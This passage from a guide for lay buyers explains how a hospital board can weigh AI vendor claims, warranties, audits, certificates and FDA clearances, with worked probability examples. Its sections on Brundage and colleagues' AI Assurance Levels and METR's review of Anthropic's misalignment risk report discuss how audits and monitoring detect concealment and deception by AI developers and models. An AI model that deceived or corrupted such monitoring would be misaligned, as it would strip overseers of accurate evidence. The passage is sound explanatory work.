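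Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. The order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) forbids it to make claims about its products without reliable evidence, and lets some schools cancel their contracts. That right does not extend to schools that had bought 15 or more scanners, or had taken part in a pilot of at least 30 days before buying. A school that pilots a product may therefore find it harder to argue later that the vendor misled it, so it should record any problems during the pilot and act on them.

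The order also gave the schools no refunds. Ferguson notes that under general contract law, a buyer misled by a seller on an important point can cancel and recover its money, but a school would have to pursue that claim itself. A vendor might therefore conclude that false advertising is profitable even if a regulator catches it. Buyers should not assume that a claim is true because it would be illegal if false. They can make a false claim more expensive for the vendor by writing the claim into the contract, with the figures and the test that will decide whether the vendor has met them.

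Some buyers had warnings before the settlement. The BBC had investigated Evolv's claims and found them false. According to Government Technology, Baltimore's public schools nevertheless signed a four-year, $5.46 million deal with Evolv in 2024, while the FTC was investigating.

Many customers stayed with Evolv. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* reports high satisfaction among schools and other venues, which said the scanners had found weapons. NBC Chicago reported that scanners at five high schools in Rockford, Illinois, which cost the school district more than $2.5 million, did detect five knives but also repeatedly reacted to laptops. But schools rarely learn about the weapons a scanner misses, so customer satisfaction is weak evidence of how many get through. Customers may also value the scanners as a deterrent, an effect the detection rate does not measure.

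### Contract terms that move the risk

A warranty gives the board evidence about the system and also pays the hospital if the system fails. An indemnity, in which the vendor promises to cover certain losses or legal claims, can do the same. If the vendor agreed to cover the $1 million of the loss that would fall on the hospital, the remaining loss would be $3 million and the approval threshold would fall from 0.80 to 0.75. The board would still not approve at 0.60. But a board that counted only the hospital's own costs would now see no loss and would approve any system, even though the harm to patients would be unchanged.

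The wording of an indemnity determines which losses the vendor covers. Microsoft promised in 2023 to defend paying customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims over the products' output, and other large AI companies made similar promises. Such an indemnity helps if a publisher sues the hospital, but not if a patient brings a claim because their urgent message went unread for two days.

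Many software contracts also cap the vendor's total liability, often at the fees the customer has paid over the previous year. A cap leaves the hospital with more of the loss and makes the warranty less informative. The table applies different caps to the $1 million warranty described earlier.

| Most the hospital could recover | Vendor's average profit if the system is sound | Vendor's average profit if it is unsound | Confidence the vendor needs for the offer to pay |
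|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $150,000 | −$600,000 | 0.80 |
| $300,000 (one year's fees) | $185,000 | −$40,000 | 0.18 |
| $200,000 | $190,000 | $40,000 | None |

A vendor that thought its system was probably unsound would still profit from offering the warranty if the cap were one year's fees. If the cap were $200,000, the vendor would profit even if it were certain the system was unsound.

The last row also describes a start-up that promises $1 million but has only $200,000 that a court could make it pay. Its warranty looks identical to one from a rich company, but it gives the hospital little money and no evidence that the system is sound. An unsound system is also likely to fail in several hospitals at once, so the hospital may have to share that $200,000 with other customers. Without any knowledge of AI, the board's finance director can check the vendor's accounts and ask for a guarantee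 from a parent company or a bank.

Insurance can back a small vendor's promise, but only if the policy covers AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds one to a general liability policy can refuse some claims arising from what an AI system wrote. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering specialist cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. An insurer that has examined the system before setting a price has its own money at stake, so its willingness to offer cover may be better evidence than the vendor's confidence. The hospital should read the exclusions in both the vendor's policy and its own, because a certificate of insurance may not list them.

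Payment by result avoids the risk that the vendor cannot pay, since the hospital keeps the money until the system meets its target. But a badly chosen target can make the system worse. If the hospital paid for each urgent message the system caught, the vendor could earn the full amount by having it mark nearly every message as urgent. The hospital could instead release half of the fee only if the system catches at least 90% of urgent messages and flags no more than 20% of routine ones. The hospital's own clinicians should regrade the sample, because the vendor has a financial reason to grade its own system generously.

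All of these terms can lose their value if the vendor replaces the underlying model. The contract should require written notice, perhaps 30 days before a change, and let the hospital run the new version on the same test messages as the old one. If the new version does worse, the hospital needs the right to keep the old one for a time or leave the contract. The warranty should also cover the new version. A vendor may need to fix a security fault sooner, so the contract can allow urgent repairs with same-day notice.

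A small hospital may not get all of these terms. When a large vendor offers every customer the same terms, as many do, its refusal to change them reveals little about whether its system is sound. The hospital can still compare the standard terms of several vendors. It learns most when a vendor negotiates other clauses freely but refuses to put its advertised accuracy in the contract.

### Questions for the vendor

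Smith School of Business' *With AI, It’s Still a Buyer Beware World*, by one of the researchers who followed the radiology managers, advises buyers to ask who labelled the data, what evidence those people used and how closely it matches the buyer's own use, and not to accept answers full of jargon. Lebovitz and colleagues regard reluctance to discuss the labels as a serious warning sign. For the message-sorting system, the board could ask:

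| Question | A bad answer |
|---|---|
| Who decided which messages were urgent in your tests, and what information did they have? | "Experts labelled the data," with no further details |
| At the setting we would use, what share of urgent messages does the system miss, and what share of routine ones does it flag? | A single accuracy score, or two figures from different settings |
| Can we see the results from every hospital that has used it, including those that stopped? | Three success stories |
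| Who paid for the independent report, and who could change it before publication? | "It was fully independent," with no test plan or contract to show it |
| How much will you pay if the system misses more urgent messages than you claim, and where would the money come from? | A payment smaller than the profit on the sale, or a promise from a company with few assets |
| Does your insurance cover mistakes made by the AI? | A certificate without the list of exclusions |
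| Which version of the model produced these results, and what happens when you change it? | "We are always improving the product" |

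## How far an outside audit should raise confidence

A vendor can also answer a board's questions with an attestation, a statement by another party, such as an audit firm, that a system or company meets some standard. An auditor has the skill and access that the board lacks, but unsound systems still sometimes pass audits. The value of a pass depends mostly on how often that happens.

### What a pass is worth

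Suppose the vendor of the message-sorting system shows the hospital board that it passed an outside audit, and the auditor passes 95% of sound systems and 40% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is 95/40, or 2.375, so the audit result raises the board's odds from 1.5 to 1 to about 3.6 to 1, a probability of 0.78. This is below the approval threshold of 0.80, so the board should still refuse. If the auditor passed only 10% of unsound systems, the likelihood ratio would be 9.5, and the board could approve with a confidence of 0.93.

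| Share of unsound systems that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Board's probability after a pass | Board's probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 4.75 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 2.375 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 65% | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A pass justifies approval without other evidence only if the auditor passes no more than about 36% of unsound systems. Passing more of the sound systems makes little difference. An auditor who passed every sound system and 40% of unsound ones would raise the board's confidence only to 0.79.

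A stricter audit can also be worth much more money. An audit that 40% of unsound systems pass is worth nothing by itself, because it cannot change the board's decision. If only 10% pass, the board would approve after a pass and gain $0.41 million on average (0.57 × 1 − 0.04 × 4).

In practice the board will not know how strict the auditor is. Suppose it thinks the auditor is equally likely to be strict, passing 95% of sound systems and 10% of unsound ones, or lax, passing 95% of both. A pass from a strict auditor would raise the probability that the system is sound to 0.93, while a pass from a lax one would leave it at 0.60. If the board does not know which kind it has, a pass should raise the probability to 0.73. This is below the midpoint of 0.77 because lax auditors pass more systems, so a pass is also evidence that the auditor is lax.

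A director can ask for the auditor's overall pass rate, which is a useful clue to how much a pass means. Suppose an auditor passes 99% of the systems it examines, and 90% of those systems are sound. Even if every sound system passes, at least 90% of the unsound ones must pass too. A rigorous auditor can also have a high pass rate if nearly all the systems are sound by the time it reports, perhaps because vendors fix faults during the audit. The board should therefore ask how many vendors had to change something before passing.

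### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Finding out how often bad products pass an audit is hard because someone has to repeat the auditors' work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water emissions. The rules required audit teams to have technical qualifications, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind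 in the study, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half continued under the old system. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how close their readings were to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

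Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. For fine particles from boilers, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

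The reform reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that did not choose or pay them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest firms.

The results also allow a rough estimate of how strongly a pass indicated that a reading was within the limit. Under the old system, about 44% of readings were over the limit, and auditors passed roughly 65% of those. Under the new system, they passed about 14% of over-limit readings. If every reading within the limit passed, the likelihood ratio of a pass was about 1.5 before the reform and 7 after it. A pass from an AI audit with the first ratio would raise the hospital board's confidence from 0.60 to 0.70, while a pass with the second would raise it to 0.91, and only the second would justify approval.

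More honest audits also led to cleaner plants. About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the comparison plants. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came mainly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so an honest report posed little risk to a plant slightly over the limit. An AI vendor may likewise fix a fault only if failing an audit would reduce its sales.

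Duflo and colleagues tested the changes only as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this part helped. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since auditors whom nobody checks can keep the extra money. More government inspections were not an obvious substitute either. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), by the same researchers, reports preliminary results in which raising inspections from two to four a year did not significantly reduce pollution.

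The new system might also work less well over a longer period, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. An AI system is also harder to recheck than a chimney, because two clinicians may disagree about whether a message is urgent, while engineers with the same instruments should get similar readings.

### Auditor shopping

Under the old system in Gujarat, a plant could look for an auditor who would give it a good report, and an auditor could win business by being known as lenient. Such "auditor shopping" can make a pass less informative even if every auditor is honest.

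Suppose each auditor passes 95% of sound systems and 40% of unsound ones, and the auditors' mistakes are independent. A vendor tries up to three auditors and shows customers only a passing result. Almost every sound system will then get a pass, but so will 78% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 2.375 to about 1.3, and a pass raises the board's confidence only to 0.66. Stricter audits remain more informative. If each auditor instead passes only 10% of unsound systems, 27% of those systems will get a pass within three attempts, and a pass still raises the board's confidence to 0.85.

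The board should ask the vendor to state in writing whether any other auditor has examined the system or started to, and what they found. This will not reveal whether the vendor asked several auditors how they would run the test and hired the one with the easiest plan, because there would be no failed audit to disclose.

### Who should pay the auditor

The company under audit usually pays the auditor, and there are good reasons for this. The company controls access to the product, and one audit can serve all its customers. If the customers had to arrange the audit, each might wait for another to pay and then ask to see the result. Auditors also have reputations to protect, and Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

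Other arrangements keep some of these advantages while giving the auditor less reason to please the vendor.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor chooses and pays the auditor | One audit serves every customer | The vendor can shop for a lenient auditor |
| The vendor pays in advance, whatever the result | A bad result does not cost the auditor this year's fee | The auditor may still want next year's contract |
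| The vendor pays into a fund, and someone else chooses the auditor | The vendor cannot shop or dismiss the auditor | Somebody must run the fund and persuade vendors to join |
| Customers choose and pay the auditor | The auditor works for the people who rely on the result | Customers may wait for one another, and the vendor may refuse access |
| The vendor chooses and pays, but an outside body rechecks some audits | Careless auditors risk exposure | Rechecks may be too rare to matter |

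Public companies in the United States use the last arrangement. They hire their own financial auditors, but a 2002 law created a separate board to oversee and inspect the auditors' work. The Journal of Accountancy reports that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in significantly fewer cases in the board's 2025 inspections than in its 2024 inspections.

A single hospital cannot set up a central fund, but a group of ten might. The group could ask the vendor to pay it the audit fee, choose the auditor itself, and set aside part of the money for a second auditor to repeat some of the tests. The second auditor should choose messages the vendor has not seen, because a vendor that knows the test messages could tune its system to them. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of audit visits in advance and could similarly have run their cleaning equipment just for those visits.

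### Credit ratings

Credit ratings provide further evidence on who should pay, because the same agencies have been paid in different ways. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. American agencies first sold ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began to charge borrowers instead, possibly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

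Moody's began charging borrowers a few years before Standard & Poor's did, so John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in a 2012 study. While only Moody's charged borrowers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's also began charging them in 1974, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds on which the agency had more reason to be generous, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, but this pattern is hard to explain unless the fees played a part.

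Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results. Griffin and Tang (2011) looked at one agency's ratings of CDOs, investments built from bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the one paid by borrowers appeared to have more business at stake.

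An official American inquiry into the financial crisis reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The fees that issuers paid for ratings were not the only cause of these errors, since many investors with no reason to favor the issuers also failed to foresee the fall in house prices.

Paying in advance is one proposed remedy. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies under which borrowers had to pay upfront. An agency could then give a bad rating without losing that fee, though it could still lose the borrower's future business. The hospital board should therefore ask what share of the auditor's income comes from the vendor, or from anyone who sends the auditor clients.

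Reputation may restrain AI auditors even less than it restrained the rating agencies. When a borrower defaults, everyone can see that a top rating was wrong, but if an AI system marks urgent messages as routine, perhaps nobody will connect the harm to the auditor who passed it.

### The Delve affair

In 2026 a public dispute began over SOC 2 reports, which many business customers require from software vendors. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls for keeping data secure. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold AI software that was meant to prepare companies for these audits in days instead of months. Investors had valued it at $300 million, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

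*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an article published in March, accused the company Delve of faking its clients' compliance. Its pseudonymous author is a former client, according to The Tech (2026), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The article drew on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to clients' audit reports. It alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms then signed them without doing the work. It also alleged that Delve gave clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened.

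According to the consultancy Development Corporate, the investigation found the same boilerplate text, including grammatical errors, in 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports. This figure does not measure how similar the reports were overall.

Delve denied the accusations. "We have never signed an audit report," it said in a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance, adding that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports. Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc. Its statement about signing does not address the main allegation, that Delve wrote reports for other firms to sign. Templates could explain shared wording, but not conclusions written before an audit, if that happened.

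By early April, Delve had parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Delve planned to remove substandard audit firms from its network and offer clients free re-audits. Karun Kaushik, one of Delve's founders, said the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, which is an admission of poor work but not of fabricated audits.

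According to Lema, the American accountants' professional body (the AICPA) said it would act against members if the auditors involved turned out to be unlicensed or to have broken professional standards. The Journal of Accountancy later reported on the AICPA's guidance for reviewers who check audit firms' SOC 2 work. An AICPA vice president told the journal that some firms relied too heavily on outside platforms without using their own professional judgement. Neither response confirmed the allegations against Delve.

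A hospital that holds a report from one of the accused audit firms can treat the firm as an auditor of unknown strictness and give the report less weight, without deciding who is right. For the message-sorting system, even a genuine SOC 2 report should barely change the board's 0.60, because it covers data security and not how often the system misses urgent messages. AI-specific certificates also vary in what they cover.

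### Signs that a lay reader could have seen

If DeepDelver's account is accurate, the client could have noticed some of the warning signs without knowing anything about computer security. Delve first offered its service for $15,000, but cut the price to $6,000 when the client threatened to go to a competitor. For that price it also promised a second certification and a 200-hour test in which specialists try to break into the client's systems. The entire $6,000 would have paid the specialists only $30 an hour and left nothing for the audits.

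In Gujarat, the price of an audit was also below the cost of doing it properly. A low price can have an innocent explanation, since start-ups often sell at a loss to win customers, so the hospital board could ask the auditor how many hours the work took and who did it.

The speed was another sign. Delve's sales staff said a client would need to do only about ten hours of work instead of hundreds. DeepDelver also says the client could publish a web page listing its security measures before it had done any of the work. The page listed a rehearsal for recovering lost data, which the client had never done. Good software can make collecting evidence much quicker, but the client still has to do the rehearsal.

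Anyone could have compared the public pages. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* reports DeepDelver's claim that 321 of the 322 pages listed identical controls. Some repetition is normal because auditors use the same criteria for every company, but the description of the company and the problems the auditor found should differ. The hospital could ask the audit firm for another client's report, with the names removed, and compare those parts.

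Delve also reportedly tried to reassure the client by saying that it had never failed an audit. But a pass from an auditor who never fails anyone should raise confidence very little.

A hospital that buys software from one of Delve's clients would have seen only the finished report, not the price or the ready-made minutes. It can still check whether the audit firm has a licence and when other accountants last reviewed its work. The AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) says firms in its programme must have such a review every three years. But Lema points out that a new firm can sell audits before its first review, so a firm with a clean record may not have been reviewed yet.

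The board can also pick one claim in the report and ask the vendor for details. If the report says the vendor rehearsed recovering its data, a director can ask when this happened, who took part and what went wrong. A vendor that held the rehearsal should be able to answer these questions.

The people closest to an audit may have little reason to ask such questions. DeepDelver admits that the client noticed warning signs but wanted to finish quickly, and that it knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them. The web page that overstated the client's security helped it close deals, and its customers may have been just as glad to stop asking questions. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certificates prove flawed, legal liability may fall on the companies that relied on them.

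## What current AI audits, certificates and clearances cover

Even a strict auditor can vouch only for what they examined. The vendor of the message-sorting system might show the hospital board a certificate for its management procedures, a report on its data security, or a favourable review of the language model it uses. The board could have all three, all accurate, and still not know how often the system marks an urgent message as routine.

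### How to read an attestation

A director with no technical training can work out what an attestation covers by looking for six things in it. The board can ask the vendor for any that are missing.

| What to look for | What the board hopes to find | What it may find instead |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examined | This system, sorting patient messages | The company, its procedures, or the general-purpose model that the product runs on |
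| Version and settings | The version and settings the hospital will use | An earlier version or a demonstration setup |
| Access | The system itself, its logs and the staff who run it | Documents that the vendor selected |
| Standard | A stated limit on missed urgent messages | The vendor's own policy |
| Date | After the latest change to the model | Before several changes |
| What the auditor left out | A list of exclusions that do not affect the hospital | No list, or an exclusion for messages in Spanish |

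An audit's scope can matter as much as its strictness. Suppose the strict auditor from the earlier example, whose pass raised the board's probability that the system is sound to 0.93, checks only data security and a few other risks, and only a fifth of unsound systems have faults in those areas. The auditor still catches 90% of that fifth, but passes 95% of the other unsound systems, the same share as for sound ones. Overall, 78% of unsound systems now pass, so a pass raises the board's probability only to 0.65.

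An audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen at companies that build the most capable models. An auditor may examine the best-known product while a riskier version runs elsewhere. Someone may change the model's instructions, its filters or the tools it can use without changing the model itself. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe when combined. A company may protect its public service well but leave the model's files easy to steal.

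A hospital's AI system could easily be unsafe even if each part is safe on its own. A model might correctly identify urgent messages but send them to an inbox that nobody opens at weekends. An audit of the model would not reveal this, but a director who asked a nurse to trace one message from arrival to reply might find it.

### Why the settings matter

A test of AI services before the American elections of November 2026 led to a dispute about settings. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned researchers to put common voter questions to seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Claude's answers to such questions were wrong or outdated one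 time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten.

Part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive on that interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the public web version. If so, little of Claude's error rate was due to the interface.

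AI companies had made the same objection in 2024. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* described a test of several models through developer interfaces. A Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would not use the Meta model tested to ask about elections. Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first, according to Proof News' later article *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. The testers reasonably replied that developers build many apps on these interfaces, so voters may use them without knowing it.

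A hospital considering a message-sorting system needs test results for the finished product. A vendor that builds its system on another company's model will usually reach the model through a developer interface, which may lack protections added to the public chatbot. A favourable test of the chatbot may therefore not apply to the vendor's system. Even a test through the developer interface would leave out the vendor's own instructions and filters.

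A single average can also hide the result a buyer needs. Only 5.1% of answers across all the election questions contained a clear factual error, much better than the figure for questions about how to vote. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients should ask for a separate result for those patients' messages.

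### The four AI Assurance Levels

Laypeople will find it harder to judge how much access the auditors had. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer deserves. At each higher level, the auditors see more and take less on trust.

In a Level 1 audit, which provides limited assurance, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system. They test several versions through a developer interface, sometimes with the safety filters off, read a limited set of internal documents and interview key staff. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork, but otherwise they mostly accept what the company tells them.

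A Level 2 audit, which gives moderate assurance, takes at least months. The auditors see some of the model's inner workings, read logs and records of decisions, and interview staff in several departments. They rerun a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examine is the one customers use. They can therefore catch careless work and cherry-picked results.

Level 3, high assurance, requires auditors to work with the company for several years. They have full access to every model and can examine any decision they choose, and automatic monitoring alerts them to changes. Someone other than the audited company must pay them. The auditors should detect most attempts to hide problems.

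Level 4, very high assurance, is for readers who think the company may try hard to cheat. Several independent teams would inspect sites at short notice, check the computer chips for tampering and use records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

| Level | What the auditors could still miss | Estimated cost | When it might be possible, as estimated in January 2026 |
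|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| 2 | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4 | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

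Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible. To rule out a secret model, auditors would have to account for all the computing power the company had used, which is hard to do well. They would also need to run tests without exposing the company's secrets or letting the company see the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried software for such tests, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Level 4 would also require hardware that can prove what it has been running. Level 3 needs accredited auditors and a body to oversee them, both of which Brundage and colleagues were still proposing to create.

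Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies or certify AI products, and could gain from more auditing. The lists of what each level can miss are still useful, because they limit what an auditor can claim.

These levels apply to the company that builds the underlying model. Even a Level 4 audit of that company would not show how well the vendor's product sorts this hospital's messages, so it should barely change the board's 0.60. The board can still apply the distinction between the first two levels by asking whether the auditor repeated any of the vendor's tests or only read the vendor's account of them.

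### A review that states its limits

Auditors can state such limits openly, as three members of METR did in a review published in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

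A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would be true but would leave out the reason, which is the most useful part. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do much, a more capable one may not be safe. Similarly, an auditor might report that the message-sorting system had caused no harm because nurses read every message anyway. That finding would support continuing the arrangement, but not letting the system close messages on its own.

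The reviewers begin by describing their review's weaknesses. They relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its feedback but did not alter their conclusions. Examples in the internal report that were missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

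The review contains criticism, so Anthropic did not use its veto to block every unwelcome finding. But readers of a favourable review would want to know whether the company had blocked other reviews, just as a hospital would want to know whether a vendor had failed an earlier audit.

METR had much more access for a second review in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private report and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so they are not evidence that better access changes an auditor's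 verdict. The hospital board can ask any auditor for the same disclosures about redactions.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Many of the attestations a vendor can offer cover the company, not its product. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its systems and correct problems. An outside firm checks that it does so. Certificates usually last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

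The standard sets no minimum accuracy for any product, so a vendor could have an excellent procedure for investigating missed urgent messages and a system that misses a lot of them. The vendor could also follow the procedure and decide that its error rate is acceptable, even if the hospital would disagree.

The company also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers. The board should check that these include the team that builds the message-sorting system. It can also ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company uses from the standard and its reasons for leaving out others.

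In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) group ISO/IEC 42001 with guidance meant mainly for an organisation's internal use. They argue that assessors should examine both how a system was built and how it performs, because neither is enough alone. They tested such an assessment on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. It found problems specific to each tool, but two cases are too few to show how often it would miss a serious fault.

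Kim and colleagues also assume, as most people do, that good management leads to better systems, but acknowledge that they did not test this. How much a management certificate tells a board about the system is therefore largely a guess. If 60% of vendors with sound systems had a certificate, compared with 50% of vendors with unsound systems, a certificate would raise the board's probability that the system is sound from 0.60 to 0.64. The certificate may be more useful as support for a promise in the contract, such as a promise to give notice of changes, because a certified vendor should already have a procedure for handling changes.

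### SOC 2 reports with AIUC-1 certification

A newer product adds tests of the AI itself. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 report on data security with certification to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, says in *Schellman CEO* that the offering includes technical tests, repeated every quarter.

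For the hospital, this would be better evidence than a SOC 2 report alone, but business risk is a broad category. An agent could pass tests for leaking data, inventing facts and taking unauthorised actions, and still fail to recognise a slang description of chest pain. The board should ask for the test cases and check whether any required the system to judge how urgent a message was.

Quarterly retesting helps with a different problem, the age of the evidence. Suppose a strict audit of the message-sorting system has raised the board's probability to 0.93, and the vendor then changes the underlying model. The board thinks that four changes in five make no difference to whether the system is sound. After the fifth kind of change, the old audit would be worthless and the board would be back at 0.60. Its probability falls as follows:

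| Changes since the audit | Board's probability that the system is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.77 |

If the system changed every three months, a yearly audit would no longer support approval after nine months, because the probability would have fallen below the 0.80 threshold. A quarterly retest could restore the board's confidence if it tested the new version and covered the same risks.

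A vendor can still change the model the day after a retest. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings expire automatically when an important assumption behind them no longer holds, and that major changes trigger a new review. The board can ask whether a certificate works this way. If it does not, the hospital can repeat its own test whenever the vendor announces a change.

### FDA clearance of AI devices

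FDA clearance applies to a particular device with a stated use, so it is more specific than a company certificate. Most AI devices reach the American market through a process in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The process usually does not require a clinical trial. The comparison cannot show that the new device helps patients if the older one has never been shown to help them.

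An FDA clearance covers only the stated use. If the FDA clears software to move urgent chest X-rays up a queue, that is not evidence that the software can safely rule out disease. The FDA can also agree in advance to a plan for certain later changes, so the version on sale may differ from the one it first reviewed. For most devices, the agency publishes a summary of the intended use, the older device it was compared with, and the tests the manufacturer ran. A hospital director can read the intended use in a few minutes and compare it with what the hospital plans to do.

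Regulators often clear AI devices with little clinical evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only three of 1,357 devices to outcome studies. The others may still help patients, but a hospital cannot infer this from their clearance.

Recalls provide some evidence of what goes wrong after authorisation. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 60 devices were recalled a total of 182 times. About 43% of these recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Ren and colleagues found that recalls were more common among devices without a clinical study, although other differences between the devices explained part of that gap.

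Hospitals can sometimes keep using a recalled device, because the manufacturer may be able to correct the fault with a software update. Early recalls are still a reason to be cautious about new devices and to ask whether the manufacturer has tested its product on patients.

The hospital's message-sorting system may not need clearance, because American law exempts some administrative and decision-support software. A lack of clearance is therefore not necessarily a bad sign. The board should ask the vendor to explain in writing why its product is exempt, and check that the explanation matches the sales material. For example, a vendor should not tell the regulator that its product only helps with administration while telling hospitals that it recognises medical emergencies.

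### What the large AI companies have promised

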